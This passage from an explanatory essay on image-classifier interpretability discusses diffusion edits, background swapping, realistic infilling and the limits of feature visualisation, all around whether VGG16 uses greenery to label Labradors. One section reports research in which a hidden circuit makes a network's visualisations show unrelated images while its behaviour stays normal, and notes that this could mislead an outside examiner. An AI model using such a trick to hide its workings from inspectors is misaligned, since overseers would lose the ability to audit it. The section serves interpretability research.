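where the mask $S$ is close to 1 on the object and close to 0 elsewhere, and $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. (The full objective has a similar penalty on the model's compressed version of the picture.) The object can change freely, but changes to the background are costly. Users preferred the resulting pictures to those of an earlier diffusion method in 59.5% of comparisons and preferred the earlier method in 18.1%. They also rated 76.0% of the new pictures as realistic, compared with 40.4%. These ratings measure how convincing the edits look, which matters for testing, but users can't judge from the pictures which features the classifier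 relies on.

Replacing $1-S$ with $S$ protects the object and lets the background change, which is closer to what a test of the Labrador's trees would need. Augustin and colleagues used this version to raise or lower the response of individual neurons that an earlier study had marked as spurious. Raising one neuron's response added sand around a fiddler crab, and lowering it removed the sand. Changing another neuron's response had the same effect on dry grass around a prairie chicken. The animals hardly changed, but the classifier's confidence in them changed greatly. Raising a component of "great white shark" also altered the water around a fireboat and an alligator until the classifier labelled both pictures as sharks.

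These edits come close to adding or removing greenery in real photographs. But the search used the classifier's own gradients to adjust the pictures, so it may also have introduced patterns that affect the classifier but that people don't notice. Stable Diffusion has its own associations too, so when it adds sand, it might also change the light or the crab's colour.

Augustin and colleagues also checked another set of findings on unedited photographs. They searched for pictures that CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, assigned to a class with much higher probability than an ordinary ImageNet classifier did. The results suggested that CLIP confuses waffles with waffle irons, and a spoon on a wooden table with a wooden spoon. They then retrieved real photographs of waffles and of spoons on wooden tables from LAION-5B, a large web collection, and CLIP made the same mistakes.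 These examples confirm that the errors aren't artefacts of Stable Diffusion, but they don't show how common the errors are. CLIP made a related error on 14% of ImageNet's validation photographs of viaducts, which it labelled "steel arch bridge".

### Exchanging the backgrounds

Combining real backgrounds with real objects is a more direct way to measure the backgrounds' effect. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, including dogs, birds and insects. They cut out the objects and pasted each onto the background of another photograph, either from the same class or from a randomly chosen one.

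Classifiers trained on ImageNet were 6 to 14 percentage points less accurate with random backgrounds than with backgrounds from the same class. ResNet-50's accuracy was 96.2% on the original photographs, 82.3% with a background from the same class, and 76.3% with a random one. The first drop, of about 14 points, was probably due in large part to the cutting and pasting, so the full drop of about 20 points probably overstates the effect of backgrounds.

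The team also looked for a misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the classifier name the background's class instead of the object's. One background from an insect photograph caused a ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes to answer "insect" for 52% of objects that weren't insects. These figures describe the worst backgrounds in a large selection, so they can be high even if most backgrounds have little effect.

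A network trained on the nine classes classified about 35% of test photographs correctly when it saw the full photograph but incorrectly when the object had a random background. Xiao and colleagues conclude that classifying these photographs correctly requires the background. However, the network may also have failed because the new background was associated with another class, or because the object was poorly cut out.

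Networks trained only on backgrounds reached 40% to 50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. This measures how much a network can learn from backgrounds when it has nothing else to learn from, rather than how much a finished classifier uses them. The ordinary ResNet-50, trained on complete ImageNet photographs, got only 17.8% on pictures with the object replaced by pieces of background. An ordinary network can therefore leave much of the available background information unused.

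Xiao and colleagues' dog class combines 116 ImageNet classes, so their results can't show whether greenery helps VGG16 choose between a Labrador and a golden retriever. A network that labeled every golden retriever on grass a Labrador would still be scored as correct, because both breeds belong to the dog class.

### Where current classifiers stand

Newer networks still depend on context. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP, on separate object classes instead of nine broad groups. Accuracy fell by about 12 to 16 percentage points when they placed objects on black, white or noisy backgrounds. When they removed the objects and filled the holes with plausible scenery, six representative models still predicted the missing object's class correctly 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1%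 for random guessing among 1,000 classes.

The team also pasted objects into scenes that were more or less related to them. To measure how related two classes are, they compared the weights $u_i$ and $u_j$ that a classifier uses to compute the two class scores:

$$D_{ij}=1-\frac{u_i\cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert}$$

They rescaled this distance and averaged it over ten classifiers. They assigned each background the class of the object it originally contained. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points from the most similar to the most dissimilar pairs, and it trended downward for all 35 models.

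The result could be partly circular because the distance between classes comes from classifiers. Distances from three independently pretrained networks gave the same decline, but distances based on the meanings of the class names did not. The decline therefore depends on how visually similar two classes are as measured by a network, which may differ from how closely people associate them.

Most backgrounds, mainly nature scenes, interfered more the less related they were to the object. A smaller group, more often scenes with human surroundings, had the opposite effect. Bersch and colleagues suggest that nature scenes look more alike and so create stronger expectations. This makes greenery a plausible cue for an animal class, but doesn't establish that VGG16 uses it for Labradors.

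They also examined why one vision transformer failed. This type of network divides a picture into patches and combines information from them into a final answer. In some failures, many patches still supported the correct object, but the final answer did not. A procedure that re-evaluated the patches raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the pictures used to develop it. The background may therefore determine the answer even when a picture contains a clear object. VGG16 combines information differently, so it may not fail in the same way.

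### Replacing greenery with something plausible

Testing whether trees matter in real Labrador photographs means replacing them with something else. Grey patches are a poor choice because classifiers rarely see them in training. In an example from Agarwal and Nguyen's *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, a ResNet-50 gave a photograph of a freight car a probability of 0.832 for the correct class. Greying out much of the background, with the car still visible, lowered the probability to 0.003. When a generative network filled the same regions with plausible scenery instead, the probability was 0.898. The grey version alone would have wrongly suggested that the classifier needed those parts of the background.

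Grey patches also push classifiers towards particular wrong answers. In 100,000 partly greyed pictures made from 200 photographs, about a fifth of the top labels were "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-woods", a mushroom. When the patches were filled with realistic content instead of grey, the top labels were spread almost evenly over many classes.

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, express the idea of realistic removal mathematically. If $x_r$ is the region to remove and $x_{\setminus r}$ is the rest of the picture, the classifier's output without the region is

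$$p(c\mid x_{\setminus r})=\mathbb E_{x_r\sim p(x_r\mid x_{\setminus r})}\bigl[p(c\mid x_{\setminus r},x_r)\bigr]$$

To estimate the classifier's output with a region removed, the method averages the output over plausible fillings from a generative network. It can then search for the smallest region whose removal lowers the class score, or for the smallest region that keeps the score high when everything else is replaced. Chang and colleagues measured the score in log-odds and preferred the second search because lowering a score is too easy. For example, a filling can reduce the probability of "Labrador" by adding slight evidence for any of the 999 other classes.

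They applied the method to AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, and found differences that would matter for the Labrador question. For one photograph of a bird, AlexNet relied more on the body, while VGG and ResNet relied more on the head. One example can't establish a general difference, but classifiers trained on the same photographs may use different parts of them.

Agarwal and Nguyen argue against replacing everything except the important region, because this usually means inventing a background around an object. Their filling network had learned to do the opposite, and it sometimes generated feathers or beaks where the background should be. They therefore preferred to delete the object and have the network fill the gap by extending the surrounding scenery.

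One study compared ways of deleting an object by removing the bird from each of 1,000 photographs and then running a species classifier on the edited images. The classifier had correctly identified the species in 92.3% of the originals.

| What replaced the bird | Photographs still labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| A blurred version of the bird | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generated scenery | 8.9% |
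| Random noise | 4.4% |

Blurring clearly leaves too much of the bird. But a lower figure isn't always better, because noise can also stop the classifier from using the background that remains. The 8.9% for generated scenery may even reflect successful removal, if the classifier recognised the species from its habitat. It could also come from traces of the bird around the edges, or from something the filling added. Xiao and colleagues avoided generative filling because of this last risk, warning that a network trained on many images of insects on flowers might fill a hole in a flower with an insect.

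The usual tests of these methods can also penalize correct maps. Chang and colleagues measured how much of a heat map lay outside the box around the labelled object, and treated a smaller amount as better. Agarwal and Nguyen tested how well their maps located the object. If a classifier uses the grass beside a dog, a correct map should highlight the grass, but it would score worse on both tests for doing so.

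Realistic filling makes it hard to test whether VGG16 relies on greenery. If an experimenter removes part of the lawn around a Labrador, the most plausible filling is more lawn, so the score will hardly change even if VGG16 relies heavily on grass. The experimenter has to replace all the grass with a different but equally realistic setting, such as a carpet. Some replacements should be outdoor scenes without plants, such as a beach, to separate the effect of greenery from that of being outdoors.

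### When the picture and the behaviour come apart

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that the synthetic pictures a visualisation method produces can be completely unrelated to how a network treats photographs. They added a small circuit to Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier, that detected whether the input was a photograph or a synthetic picture. The circuit passed on the response of, say, a feather detector for photographs but a doughnut detector for synthetic pictures. Visualising the "feather" output would therefore produce pictures of doughnuts.

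The researchers could even make the visualisations show the Mona Lisa. Altering the visualisations of the whole last layer reduced the network's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Someone who sells a digital lock could in principle use such a circuit to mislead an outside examiner. There is no reason to think VGG16 contains one, but the experiment shows that a network can behave normally on photographs and still produce uninformative synthetic images.

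They then asked whether something similar happens in an unmodified network. If a synthetic "cat" shows which features the network uses to recognize real cats, it should activate similar units in the layers before the last. For each layer of Inception-V1, they compared the activations from a synthetic picture with those from photographs of the same class. They scaled the similarity so that 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 meant as similar as photographs of different classes.

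The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third, so the network processed the synthetic pictures largely differently from real ones, even though it gave them the same label. Anyone with VGG16 could run this test on the 2018 "Labradors" and real Labradors. A low similarity would make it more likely that the trees influenced the label only in artificial images, but it wouldn't prove this, because the difference might come from the fabric or the white background. Pictures from a diffusion model might score higher on this test than those Geirhos and colleagues used, which came from a method without a learned prior.

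The mathematical argument starts from the fact that the reconstructions approximate the inputs with the highest and lowest outputs. Suppose two classifiers both give a Labrador probability of 0.99 to a dog on grass and 0.01 to a picture with neither. The first gives 0.98 to a dog alone and 0.02 to grass alone, and the second reverses these two values. Both classifiers have the same highest- and lowest-scoring pictures, even though the first recognises dogs and the second recognises grass.

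Geirhos and colleagues proved that this problem applies to neural networks in general, including those trained in the usual way. Knowing the two extreme inputs and their outputs can't guarantee a better prediction for a new picture than guessing the midpoint of the two outputs. In the example, the midpoint is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.48 for both the dog and the grass. The theorem doesn't show how often such pictures mislead people in practice. Geirhos and colleagues still consider them useful for exploring a network, but advise against using them to confirm a hypothesis. In the hummingbird study, for example, a synthetic bird feeder suggested the hypothesis, and photographs of real feeders confirmed it.

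An experiment by Borowski and colleagues (2021) suggests that synthetic pictures give people some help in predicting how a network will respond to real images. Participants saw pictures that strongly activated part of a network, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 82% of the time after seeing synthetic pictures and 92% after seeing real photographs, where guessing would give 50%. The experiment tested features inside a network, not class labels such as "Labrador", but it suggests that someone with access to ImageNet might learn more about VGG16 from the real photographs with the highest Labrador scores than from the 2018 pictures.
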